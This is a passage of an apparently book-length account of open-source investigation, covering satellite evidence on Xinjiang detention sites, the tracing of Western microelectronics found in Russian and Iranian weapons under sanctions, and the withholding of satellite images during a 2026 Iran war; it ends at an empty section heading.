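A month later, in September 2020, ASPI published a database of more than 380 suspected detention sites. ASPI's *Uncovering China's Muslim gulag* (2020) explains that night-time satellite images were among the best ways to find them. ASPI sorted the sites into four tiers by their visible security. Two researchers at RAND, an American research organization, disagreed with its reading of the top two tiers. Robinson and Mann (2021), in *Investigating the Growth of Detention Facilities in Xinjiang Using Nighttime Lighting*, compared the layouts with China's construction rules for prisons:

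| Tier | Sites | What the images show | ASPI's reading | RAND's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | Light security, often linked to factories | Re-education camp | Same |
| 2 | 94 | Heavier security | Re-education camp | Same |
| 3 | 72 | Secure housing with recreation areas and offices | High-security detention | Long-term prison |
| 4 | 107 | Fortified cell blocks, mostly without recreation areas | Maximum-security prison | Pretrial or short-term detention |

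The disagreement covers nearly half of the sites. Both sides thought these sites held people against their will, but an image can't show whether a court had sentenced the detainees.

The BuzzFeed and ASPI counts look similar but are not independent, because each team used earlier researchers' lists and an ASPI researcher advised BuzzFeed. The two teams also counted differently. One BuzzFeed site may contain two or three facilities, while ASPI listed neighboring facilities separately.

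### China's changing account

Chinese officials at first denied that the camps existed. In February 2018 a Chinese consul general in Kazakhstan said, "we do not have such an idea in China." That August, officials told a UN committee that Xinjiang had no re-education centers, only vocational centers for people who had committed minor offenses.

In October 2018 the government began to defend the program openly. Xinjiang's authorities revised a regulation to provide for "education and transformation" bodies, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP condemns "Legalization" of internment camps* (2018). A week later the region's chairman, Shohrat Zakir, described the centers at length in Xinhua's *Interview with Xinjiang government chief on counterterrorism, vocational education and training* (2018). Zhang thought the government had decided it was more effective to admit to the camps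 and justify them as counterterrorism.

The fullest official account is *Vocational Education and Training in Xinjiang* (2019), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. It states that terrorists and extremists carried out several thousand attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and 2016. It describes the camps as centers that offered free residential courses in Chinese, law, job skills and "deradicalization" and did not restrict personal freedom. According to the paper, trainees included people whose involvement in extremism was too minor to be a crime, people whom prosecutors had decided not to charge, and former prisoners whom courts still considered dangerous.

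In July 2019, officials announced that most trainees had graduated. That December, Zakir announced that all of them had, and that the centers would now be open to anyone, with people free to come and go (Cui, 2019, *Trainees 'have all graduated' from centers*).

The official account makes it hard to believe that attendance was voluntary. According to that account, courts ordered the former prisoners to attend, and people who might otherwise face charges had to be willing to be trained to receive leniency. Leaked government documents from 2017 described measures to prevent escapes and indicated that there were armed guards. China's embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news," according to ICIJ, which had published them. But they are consistent with the watchtowers in the tenders and the walls in the images, which Zenz and Zhang had found before the leak.

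Another leak, from Karakax County, listed the reasons for individual detentions. *The Karakax List* found that officials had interned people "for all sorts of reasons," and that foreign connections were a significant reason but not the main one.

### Closed camps and new prisons

The claim that the centers had emptied was partly true. In May 2021 Amnesty International examined images of 29 camps that former detainees had described. Amnesty's *The debate around the evolution of the internment camp system* reports that nearly all of them, including every converted building, lost their security features between 2018 and 2020 and were probably no longer camps.

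Meanwhile, the government was building larger and more secure compounds. ASPI found construction at 61 or more sites between July 2019 and July 2020, and about half were higher-security facilities, according to Sight Magazine. In Kashgar, builders finished a camp with 13 five-story residential buildings and a 14-meter wall in January 2020, a month after Zakir's announcement. BuzzFeed found that several old camps had lost their fences as a bigger compound opened nearby, which suggests the authorities moved at least some detainees there.

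RAND found far fewer closures than Amnesty. Robinson and Mann (2021), in *Have Any of Xinjiang's Detention Facilities Closed?*, used nighttime light as a sign of activity and judged that about 87 percent of ASPI's sites were still active in mid-2020. They checked images of the 51 sites that had dimmed sharply for empty parking lots, uncleared snow and demolition, and concluded that 11 had probably closed. That figure is best read as a minimum, because they counted a site as open when the images were inconclusive, and a camp that had become a school would still be lit. Light from neighboring buildings could also affect the result, since each pixel in the light data was about 350 meters wide.

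The samples also differed. Amnesty's came from people who had been released, mostly from the early camps, while RAND's included prisons and police detention centers. RAND's data suggest a shift from camps to prisons. *Explaining Variation in the Growth and Decline of Detention Facilities across Xinjiang* (Robinson and Mann, 2021) found that re-education centers were more likely to have dimmed, while many long-term prisons were still growing brighter in 2019 and 2020.

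In July 2023 AFP reporters tried to visit 26 of ASPI's sites. VOA's *Blocked Roads, Crumbling Camps as China Moves Xinjiang Detentions Out of Sight* reports that ten appeared to be operating, five were disused and seven had been converted, some into schools. At one site a policeman told the reporters, "This is a prison." At another, children played football near sheds that still held bunk beds and sewing machines. The visits confirmed that ASPI had identified real detention sites, but the reporters could not enter any prison. Darren Byler, who studies detention in Xinjiang, told AFP that several hundred thousand people had probably gone to work in high-security industrial parks.

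### How many people

Batke's *Where did the one million figure for detentions in Xinjiang's camps come from* traces the usual estimate of one million detainees to two calculations made in 2018, not to satellite images. In one, Zenz used a leaked police document that listed about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties. In 27 counties with large minority populations, it listed 693,273 detainees among 4.45 million adults. Batke gives this as 12.3 percent, though the two figures work out to 15.6 percent. Zenz rounded down to 10 percent, assumed half that rate in areas with a Han Chinese majority, and got a total of just over a million.

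The other estimate came from Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a group in Washington. It interviewed eight Uyghurs from eight villages, whose estimates of the share detained averaged 12.8 percent. The group rounded this down to 10 percent and applied it to the whole region, which gave 1.1 million. The sample was tiny, and all eight villages were in the south, where detention was probably heaviest. Zenz's estimate used much broader data but depended on the leaked document being genuine.

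Critics at the Grayzone, an American website, attacked both estimates. The China Project's *Taking China's counterterrorism narrative — but also the scale of arbitrary detentions — seriously* replied that interviews, Zenz's work, satellite images and government documents all led to the same conclusion. That overstates the evidence from the images, which can show only how much room there was. BuzzFeed News' *China Can Lock Up A Million Muslims In Xinjiang At Once* (2021) measured 347 compounds and calculated from China's building standards that they had space for 1,014,883 people. The cells could have been half empty or, as many former detainees described, badly overcrowded.

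A camp's capacity is hard to judge from outside because it depends on how detainees are housed. Experts who studied the camp at Dabancheng estimated that it could hold 11,000 people in single rooms or 130,000 in dormitories.

Later evidence has made a total of around a million detainees more plausible. According to ChinaFile, a leaked June 2018 speech by China's minister of public security supports estimates of one to two million. Zenz (2019), in *Brainwashing, Police Guards and Coercive Internment*, called his own higher figure of 1.5 million a "speculative upper limit." It is often unclear whether an estimate covers everyone ever detained or only those held at one time. China calls the figure of a million a "groundless lie" but has never published its own.

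### Sanctions and the import ban

The United States imposed sanctions on Xinjiang's Communist Party chief, Chen Quanguo, in July 2020. In March 2021 the European Union, Britain and Canada joined the United States in sanctioning other Xinjiang officials. China responded the same day with sanctions on European politicians and researchers, including Zenz. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. That October, however, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the office's report.

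The most far-reaching response was an American import ban. US lawmakers had voted for one by September 2020, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China running 380 detention centres in Xinjiang* (2020), and the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act became law in December 2021. Since June 2022, US customs has presumed that anything made even partly in Xinjiang involved forced labor. Importers can bring in such goods only with clear and convincing evidence that no forced labor was involved.

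This presumption addresses a gap in the evidence that researchers could not fill from outside. Images showed factories inside many compounds, but not who worked there or which shipments contained the goods. Under an ordinary ban, customs would have needed that evidence for each shipment, whereas the new law requires the importer to produce it. Killing reports that human rights lawyers and policy specialists told the BuzzFeed team its work had informed their own, though this doesn't show that the law depended on the team's work.

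## Western microelectronics in Russian and Iranian weapons

Investigators in Ukraine remove the electronics from fallen missiles and drones and try to trace each part back to its maker and seller. Outsiders couldn't trace goods from Xinjiang's closed factories to their buyers, but these investigators can start with the finished product. They have found chips from American, European and Japanese companies in weapons that Russia built years after those companies' governments banned such sales.

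This work is only partly open-source. Ukrainian authorities control the wreckage and decide who may examine it, and researchers use some customs records that were leaked from Russia. But many of the results are public. Ukraine's military intelligence agency runs the War & Sanctions website, where visitors can rotate 3-D models of Russian drones and read the maker's name on individual chips, according to DroneXL (2026).

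### Reading the wreckage

Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that documents weapons in war zones, has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. Its investigators photograph the remains of a weapon, open the casings and record every legible marking. They had documented more than 12,000 components by 2025, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), which includes the organization's data.

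A chip usually carries its maker's logo and a part number that identifies the model. It may also have a date code and a lot code, which identifies the production batch. Many makers write the date as four digits, two for the year and two for the week, so 2302 means the second week of 2023.

The investigators send these details to the maker in a trace request, asking who bought the part. If the maker names a distributor, they ask the distributor the same question, and continue until a company can't or won't answer. Conflict Armament Research sent more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025.

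One trace began with a European company's parts, found in North Korean missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine. The company had legally exported the parts to a distributor in Hong Kong, whose reported customers were three wholesalers in China. One wholesaler had attended trade shows for business with North Korea since at least 2009, which made it a promising suspect, but the trace did not show how the parts got from China to the missile factory.

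Cheap chips rarely have serial numbers, so a maker can often identify the buyers of a batch but not of a single chip. Investigators get around this by comparing many traces. Conflict Armament Research compared hundreds of supply chains for different makers' products and found that they led to a handful of large distributors.

Fire and impact destroy many of the markings on components, and someone in the supply chain can grind them off. In a sample of nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones, investigators could identify the brand of only about 1,400. Ukrainian experts cited by CEPA, a Washington think tank, estimate that about 70 percent of the Western-branded parts in Russian drones are genuine and that the rest include counterfeits and chips that contract factories made without authorization.

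### What the counts measure

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank, published the first large study, Byrne, Somerville and Byrne's *Silicon Lifeline*, in August 2022. The researchers inspected 27 Russian weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 types of foreign component. American companies appeared to have made 317 of them, or 70 percent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Two of those companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, accounted for nearly a quarter of all the Western parts, according to Dawn's *Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank*.

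Only about 80 of the 450 types were subject to export controls, according to the Institute of Export & International Trade. Most were ordinary commercial parts, and Russia had bought many of them legally before the invasion. Finding them in the wreckage showed that Russia depended on foreign electronics, but it did not show that anyone had broken the law.

| Study | Weapons examined | What investigators found |
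|---|---|---|
| RUSI, 2022 | 27 weapons and systems | At least 450 types of foreign part |
| Conflict Armament Research, 2022–24 | 20 Shahed-type drones | All but 15 of more than 1,400 branded parts were foreign |
| Conflict Armament Research, August 2024 | One Kh-69 cruise missile | Slightly more than half of 466 dated parts were foreign |
| Ukrainian military intelligence, August 2026 | 202 weapons | 5,816 foreign parts |

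Ukraine's database had more than 2,000 components when the country's anti-corruption agency launched it in December 2023, according to NACP (2023). By September 2025 it had more than 5,000 from 177 weapons, RBC-Ukraine reported, and by August 2026 it had more than 5,800, according to LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026). Between the last two counts, the average rose only from about 28 parts per weapon to 29. The total grew because Ukraine examined more weapons, so the growth is not evidence that Russia was using more foreign parts in each one.

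Counts of foreign components also vary widely for a single type of weapon. Published figures for the Kh-101 cruise missile include 31 foreign components, more than 100 Western ones and more than 200 imported ones. For the Geran-4 drone, Ukrainian officials' figures have ranged from "more than 46" to 96. One investigator may count each model of chip once while another counts every piece, and a badly burned missile yields fewer readable parts. Comparisons between weapons are therefore most reliable when the counts come from the same study.

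The latest Ukrainian figures still show heavy use of foreign parts. In November 2026, Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said the Iskander-M ballistic missile contained more than 147 foreign parts and the Geran-5 drone and 48N6 missile more than 115 each, from at least eight countries, according to h.ua (2026). Ukraine publishes these numbers to persuade its allies to tighten sanctions, but manufacturers have confirmed some of the individual parts.

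The wreckage has also cast doubt on the popular story that Russia, under sanctions, was stripping chips from dishwashers and refrigerators to use in its weapons. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told the Senate this in May 2022, but Conflict Armament Research has seen no evidence that directly supports it. Russia was using the kinds of chip that also go into household appliances, but it could buy them new.

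### Dating a weapon

No one could have finished assembling a weapon before its newest part was made. Older parts are much weaker evidence of the assembly date, because a factory may have stored them for years.

Ukrainian forces recovered an Iranian Shahed-136 drone on April 22, 2023. Inside was a voltage converter that a company in China had made between January 9 and 15 that year. Under the four-digit system, its date code would be 2302. The calculation is simple:

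- Western governments introduced their wartime export controls on Russia in late February 2022, more than ten months before the company made the converter.
- The drone's builders can't have installed the converter before January 9, 2023.
- The drone came down 97 to 103 days after the company made the part. In that time, someone had to ship the converter to the factory, install it and deliver the drone to Russian forces.

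The drone was therefore new, and its builders had a fast supply chain. But the date code doesn't prove that anyone violated Western export controls, since the converter came from a Chinese company. To prove a violation, an investigator would need a restricted part made after the ban and some evidence of who sold it.

Investigators can infer when a Kh-101 missile was built from its 13-digit code. After an attack on Kyiv on November 23, 2022, they found one missile built between July and September and another built in October or November, according to Conflict Armament Research's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022). Russia was therefore still building cruise missiles nine months into the war. But most of the datable parts the team had previously found in Russian weapons were made between 2014 and 2021, so Russia could have built the new missiles partly from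 old stock.

Investigators disagreed more about what the manufacturing dates implied than about the dates themselves. Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research told Breaking Defense (2023) that firing missiles so soon after assembly suggested a stockpile problem and a pace that "might not be indefinitely sustainable." Russia has sustained it for years. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russian Kh-101 missile that killed 12 in Kyiv was manufactured this quarter* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky said that a Kh-101 that hit a Kyiv apartment building on May 14, 2026, was made in the second quarter of that year, so it was no more than about six weeks old. The death toll later rose to at least 24. A country that fires missiles as fast as it can make them will have a small stockpile, but its production may still be healthy.

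Date codes can also reveal changes in supply. In the Kh-69 missile, which Russia assembled between April and June 2024, 29 percent of the parts dating from 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those from 2023 and 94 percent of those from 2024. This suggests that Russia was using up old foreign stock and replacing it with its own products. The pattern could also reflect delays, since foreign parts that travel through several intermediaries take longer to arrive, and a missile will therefore contain fewer recent ones even if the total supply has not changed. In Conflict Armament Research's wider sample, about a third of the parts in Russian missiles were Russian, but only about 7 percent of those in Russian drones were.

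### Brand, factory and last shipment

Headlines about these parts often confuse the brand's home country, the country where the part was made and the country it was last shipped from. In October 2026 Ukrainian intelligence listed the foreign parts in Kometa, an antenna system that helps Russian weapons resist jamming of satellite navigation. Militarnyi reported the list under the headline *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026). A logo on a chip shows which company designed or sold it, but many American chip companies have their products made in Asia, so without further evidence "28 American-branded parts" would be more accurate.

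A 2026 investigation by the Kyiv Independent and seven other newsrooms shows how far apart the three countries can be. It traced parts from Geran-2 drones, the Russian version of the Shahed-136, using Ukrainian intelligence files, leaked Russian customs records and the manufacturers' replies.

| Part | Brand | Made in | Known route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ams-OSRAM rotation sensor, 2024 | Austria | Not given | Hong Kong, then China; probably reached Russia inside a servo drive |
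| Bosch spark plug, 2024 | Germany | China | Sold in China; reached Russia inside a Chinese engine |
| Infineon transistors, 2023 and 2024 | Germany | Not given | Unknown, but traders in China, Hong Kong and Turkey ship the brand to Russia |

The Austrian company could name the Hong Kong firm that received the sensor in July 2024 and the Chinese company it considered the end user. Customs records showed no direct deliveries of the company's products to Russia after early 2024, so the reporters thought the sensor had traveled inside a larger Chinese device. In that case, customs officers would have correctly recorded a Chinese servo drive, although anyone who took the drone apart would find an Austrian sensor.

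This also explains why no single figure exists for the share of Chinese parts. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's sanctions commissioner, told the reporters that Chinese manufacturers make most of the imported parts in Russian Shaheds. But American brands still accounted for 57 percent of the parts in such drones in 2024, down from 82 percent in 2022, according to Conflict Armament Research figures in StateWatch's *Iranian Shaheds* (2025). An engine might count as one Chinese part, while a single circuit board can add dozens of American parts to the count.

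### Following the trade

Customs officers classify goods with Harmonized System (HS) codes, whose first six digits are the same in nearly every country. Chapter 85 covers electrical machinery, heading 8542 covers integrated circuits, and code 854231 covers processors and controllers. The system was designed for collecting tariffs, so one code can include chips for both washing machines and missiles.

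The European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan used the parts found in weapons in Ukraine to decide which customs codes to watch. Their shared Common High Priority List has had 50 codes since February 2024. The top tier is integrated circuits, and the second is communications and navigation electronics. Lower tiers include other components, bearings, optical parts, test equipment and computer-controlled machine tools. When Conflict Armament Research checked the list against three types of weapon from Ukraine, it covered more than 90 percent of the parts. The top tier alone covered about 40 percent of the parts in the Kh-69 and more than a quarter of those in Shahed-type drones.

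Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers have had to find other records. The most useful are customs records of individual shipments, which commercial data companies sell and which sometimes leak. These records often name the brand, so researchers can list everyone who shipped a given brand to Russia, then look up when each seller was founded and what else it sells.

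This kind of search exposed the intermediaries. Between January 2024 and March 2025, 178 companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong, sent Russia 672 shipments of sanctioned parts from European makers, according to Kyiv Post's *EU-Made Parts Found in Killer Russian Drones Despite Sanctions*. TechRadar's *Ukraine uncovers thousands of Western-made parts hidden inside Russian missiles and drones* reported that another investigation counted nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods, worth close to $4 billion, between 2022 and 2024, some of them sent through a single Hong Kong address. The average shipment was worth about $5,000, small enough to look like ordinary business.

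Hong Kong appeals to such traders because a company there does not need a physical office or a resident owner. Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities knew of the transactions it traced. Most of the intermediaries had no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean governments and seemed to be motivated by profit.

Russian weapons makers changed suppliers quickly. KB Navis, which makes a satellite-navigation unit for several missiles, had bought equipment from a European subsidiary. That trade stopped immediately after February 2022, and at the same time KB Navis sharply increased its purchases from a company in China.

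In 2023, 56.3 percent of Russia's high-priority imports came from mainland China, 19.3 percent from Hong Kong, 5.7 percent from Turkey and 4.2 percent from the United Arab Emirates, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Using the Financial System to Enforce Export Controls*. About 40 percent of the goods were products of companies headquartered in countries that had imposed sanctions on Russia.

The evidence on Central Asia and the Caucasus is mixed. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing export controls learning from and using the financial system*, pointed to massive increases in technology imports by Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan and thought the goods probably ended up in Russia. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found little sign of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs-union partners, though they did see suspicious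 growth in some categories, such as Swedish, American and Latvian exports of network equipment. National totals can't show whether goods are diverted through Turkey, the Emirates or Hong Kong, because those places import so much for themselves that extra goods for Russia would barely show.

### Volumes and prices

Two researchers using sound methods can reach very different conclusions about how much the controls reduced Russia's supply.

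| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority imports, January–October 2023 | $8.77 billion, 10% below the pre-sanctions level | KSE Institute |
| High-priority imports, all of 2023 | $12.5 billion, 2% below the prewar level | FREE Policy Briefs |
| High-priority imports in the 2026 tracker | Down by more than half for an extended period | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| China's share of these imports | 25–30% before the war, about 75–85% now | Risinger and Hilgenstock |

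The first row comes from *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), a study by the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute. Risinger and Hilgenstock work at the same institute but used different data. The 2024 study analyzed individual shipments into Russia, while their tracker adds up what other countries report exporting to Russia. The tracker does not include the Emirates, and its data for Hong Kong and Kazakhstan are incomplete. Sellers who fear sanctions also have reason to misstate the destination.

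Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that their data still capture 97 to 98 percent of Russia's imports of these goods. If so, missing countries can't explain most of the gap between the studies. The rest could come from a real decline after 2023 or from differences in which goods each study counted. China's own figures suggest some decline. According to OSW, a Polish research institute, China's exports of high-priority goods to Russia were $1.9 billion in the first half of 2025, about 7 percent lower than a year earlier. The evidence suggests that the controls substantially reduced the trade at first and that much of it had recovered by 2023, but the size of the later decline is uncertain.

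The Chinese share is also hard to interpret because, for processors and another major class of chips, Hong Kong took over most of the trade that the sanctioning countries had lost. Risinger and Hilgenstock suggest that Russia may still be getting much the same Western-made chips by a different route.

Prices provide separate evidence that Russia has had difficulty obtaining sanctioned goods. Korhonen and Simola (2025) examined what other countries charged Russia in *From sanctions to price surges*. The median price of sanctioned goods from China rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for sanctioned goods from elsewhere, according to Fortune (2025). Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reported that Turkish prices for such goods rose 25 to 55 percent relative to other exports.

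Ball bearings, which are on the high-priority list, show why the value of a trade can mislead. China's exports of them to Russia rose 76 percent in value over those three years, but the quantity fell 13 percent. The change in price is:

1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02

Russia was paying about twice as much for each unit, so the dollar total rose even though it received fewer units.

The tracker's price comparison is more striking but harder to interpret. In 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for high-priority goods, a premium of about 300 percent. It already paid a premium in 2021, possibly because it bought higher-quality goods or smaller lots. Russia's premium over what the whole world pays all suppliers has been below 50 percent for most of the war. The figures differ because they use different benchmarks and because Russia's other suppliers charge it little or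 no premium for the two most valuable groups of goods, which lowers the overall figure. Risinger and Hilgenstock don't claim that sanctions caused the premium, and they warn that the results depend heavily on how they handle outliers and average the prices.

Machine tools are the only tier of the list in which Russia has increased its imports since the controls began, despite the overall decline. It pays nearly 300 percent more for them than China's other customers do. Russia evidently needed the tools to expand its weapons factories and had nowhere else to buy them.

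### Iran's drones and the move to Russia

Iran had spent years buying foreign electronics under sanctions before Russia needed its drones. In November 2022 investigators examined four drones in Ukraine: a Shahed-131, two Shahed-136s and a larger Mohajer-6, according to the Jerusalem Post. They compared the four with Iranian drones documented in the Middle East since 2017 and concluded that Iran had built them, Euronews reported.

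One Japanese component shows that the supply network was already several years old by 2023, when Conflict Armament Research found the part in a Shahed-136 in Ukraine. UN experts had seen the same model of component in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer confirmed that the parts came from a production batch it had sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017, with a Chinese electronics firm as the supposed end user. The Hong Kong company is now under sanctions but was not at the time.

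Iran also made some parts itself. In July 2023 Conflict Armament Research identified an Iranian company, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan, as the maker of two types of component in the drones. The company was not on any UN, EU or US sanctions list at the time. Other parts were Chinese or Iranian copies of Western products, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

Russia then arranged to build the drones itself at Alabuga, an industrial zone about 900 kilometers east of Moscow. Leaked emails indicate that Sahara Thunder, a front company for Iran's defense ministry, agreed to supply components and metals. Russia paid partly in gold, through an intermediary in the United Arab Emirates. Ships carried advanced components across the Caspian Sea, sometimes with their tracking equipment switched off.

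In July 2023, investigators in Ukraine documented the remains of two drones built in Russia. The United States sanctioned Sahara Thunder in April 2024. By then Russia was producing drones in large numbers, and some of its supply lines no longer ran through Iran. According to frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, a Ukrainian officer had reported in 2023 that Russia was replacing the Iranian engine with one from a company in Beijing. The Chinese engine is nearly identical to the German Limbach L550.

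The Geran-2 drone still depended on foreign parts after production moved to Russia. Ukrainian intelligence found 294 foreign components in one from Alabuga and 112 in one from the Kupol plant in Izhevsk. Sources disagree on whether Kupol's lower count reflects greater use of Russian parts. In Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Three Types of Shahed Drones Against Ukraine*, a Ukrainian official described the Kupol version as using more domestic parts, but the intelligence files obtained by the Kyiv Independent describe more Russian-made parts in the Alabuga drone and more Chinese ones in the Kupol drone.

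The way investigators count parts may explain some of this. In the Alabuga drone, a power unit assembled in Russia contained many American, European, Japanese and Taiwanese chips, and investigators could count each one. They might count a sealed Chinese module as a single part. A lower count of foreign parts can therefore mean that a factory is buying more finished equipment from abroad.

Russian drone output has grown sharply. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that Russia made at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones at Alabuga in the first eight months of 2024. By the end of 2025 it was making about 3,000 a month, according to Ukrainian air force statistics. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported a plan for 11,000 strike drones that month, though that figure covers many models.

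In November 2025 Ukraine published details of the parts inside a Shahed-107, a newer Iranian drone that Russia was using near the front. They included parts from American, Swiss, Chinese, Japanese, Taiwanese, Dutch and Irish brands, according to the Kyiv Independent's *HUR exposes foreign-made backbone of Russia's Shahed-107 drone striking Ukraine's front line*.

### What tracing changed

The clearest result is the high-priority list, which gave banks, exporters and customs officers a common set of goods to check. Before 2022 governments paid little attention to most of these commercial parts, and the wreckage showed which ones mattered.

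Tracing components also identified people and organizations to sanction. Governments had imposed nearly 24,000 sanctions on people and organizations linked to Russia by August 2026, according to Livingstone (2026), in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles*, but Russian missile makers could replace an intermediary almost as quickly as governments could sanction it. For example, the United States sanctioned JSC Morion, whose oscillators are in several Russian missiles, in October 2024, and the European Union followed in February 2025. Morion went on importing components through a Chinese company that was under US sanctions but not European ones.

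Criminal cases have been slower and fewer than listings, but a prison sentence is harder to evade. In 2023 US prosecutors charged three people with shipping electronics to Russia through companies in Brooklyn, and said that parts of the same make and model had turned up in Russian weapons in Ukraine. All three pleaded guilty. Vlasiuk credits cooperation between Ukraine's security service and the FBI with closing "quite a number" of supply lines.

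Some makers have changed their contracts and checks. Infineon includes a "No Russia" clause in its distribution agreements and prints the ban on every delivery note. Vlasiuk said in October 2026 that Ukraine now finds almost no Dutch parts in Russian weapons, according to BlackSeaNews (2026). By contrast, he said, nine out of ten Russian drones contained parts from STMicroelectronics, the Swiss-based chipmaker. If Dutch parts have nearly disappeared, makers or their governments can do more than many have done, although Russia may have found cheaper substitutes.

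Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues found statistical evidence that company policies matter. Russia relied more on intermediaries and paid higher mark-ups for products from companies that took a stricter public position on serving the Russian market. Prices for Western brands also rose by up to 35 percentage points more than prices for similar goods under neutral brands. But some buyers switched to neutral brands, and this offset 23 to 40 percent of the fall in Western-brand imports.

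Manufacturers mainly defend themselves by saying they can't track cheap, general-purpose parts after the first sale. Texas Instruments responded to the RUSI study by saying that its parts in Russian weapons were designed for commercial products, according to HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022). A European maker of a relay found in a North Korean missile told Conflict Armament Research that it mass-produced the relay without serial numbers for many civilian industries, sold it through several distributors, and had no control over later sales, including those online.

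Much of the makers' defense is true. No maker can monitor every resale of a part that costs a few dollars, and Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that any of them had knowingly supplied these weapons programs. But some makers can identify who bought their parts. ams-OSRAM could name two buyers of its sensor, and the European company whose parts were in the North Korean missiles could name its Hong Kong distributor. A maker can require distributors to identify their customers, and can stop supplying any distributor whose parts keep turning up in drones. Because so many traces lead to the same few distributors, these checks could work without tracking every chip.

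Russia can respond by buying products that already contain the parts. Reporters used leaked customs records to find hundreds of shipments of individual chips, but such records would not show an Austrian sensor inside a Chinese servo drive or a German spark plug inside a Chinese engine. Someone would have to recover a drone and take it apart to find the part, and would then need the Chinese manufacturer's help to learn how it got there.

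## The withholding of satellite images during the 2026 Iran war

Most of the investigations described so far depended on companies willing to sell satellite images. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and during the war that spring the two main American suppliers cut off most images of the Middle East. Planet, whose daily coverage had made the Yumen discovery possible, withheld them indefinitely from April 4 at the US government's request. The government did not use shutter control, its legal power to order companies to withhold images.

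### From the first strikes to the blackout

Commercial images were easy to get in the first week. By March 1, news organizations such as WYSU were publishing Planet's pictures of smoke over the Konarak naval base in southern Iran (*Satellite images provide view inside Iran at war*, 2026). On March 2, CNN showed a still-smoking operations center at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). On March 3, The New York Times published a preliminary list of damage to US military sites around the Gulf.

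Other images showed a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, where a missile killed about 175 people, most of them children, on the first day of the war. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that journalists used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. President Trump denied that the United States was involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the strike was under investigation and that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." By early April many news organizations were reporting that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible, though Hegseth later told Congress that the investigation was still going on.

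Planet tightened its restrictions in three steps:

| Date in 2026 | What Planet did | Planet's account of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Held new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for 4 days | Did not say whether Washington had asked |
| March 9–11 | Extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran and allied bases | Its own decision, after consulting experts inside and outside government |
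| April 4 | Withheld all images of the region taken since about March 9, indefinitely | A voluntary request from the US government |
| By July 5 | Restored about 250,000 images taken since March 9 | Not reported |

The first hold did not cover Iran, according to TRT World's *Leading satellite firm holds Gulf states images for 96 hours* (2026). But the Ukrainian news site Hvylya reported that a researcher found that same day that pictures of the Iranian coast had disappeared, though they had been available a day earlier. Sources also differ on when the 14-day delay began. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* dates Planet's note to customers to March 9, while CJR dates it to March 11. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that Planet and Vantor denied at that stage that any government had ordered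 the restrictions. The first delayed images showed ships on fire in an Iranian port and destroyed buildings at an American base, according to The Pioneer's *Satellite images reveal Iran war damage*.

In an April 4 email to customers, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Planet said the government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery." Planet expected the withholding to last until the war ended. In the meantime, it would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

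Vantor had a separate policy under which, during conflicts, it may limit who can order new images or buy existing ones of places where American and allied forces are operating or where adversaries are attacking. According to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026), Vantor said that the government had not contacted it and that it had for years reserved the right to set such limits. That is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the government had asked all providers. Vantor gave the media some sharp images early in the war, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, but within days it stopped releasing any from the Gulf.

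In early July, Planet gave customers access to the images it had held back. A BBC analysis of them found destruction across nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). The United States resumed its attacks on July 7. Access was still only partly restored in late November, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which relays a New York Times opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs.

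### Shutter control and how to avoid using it

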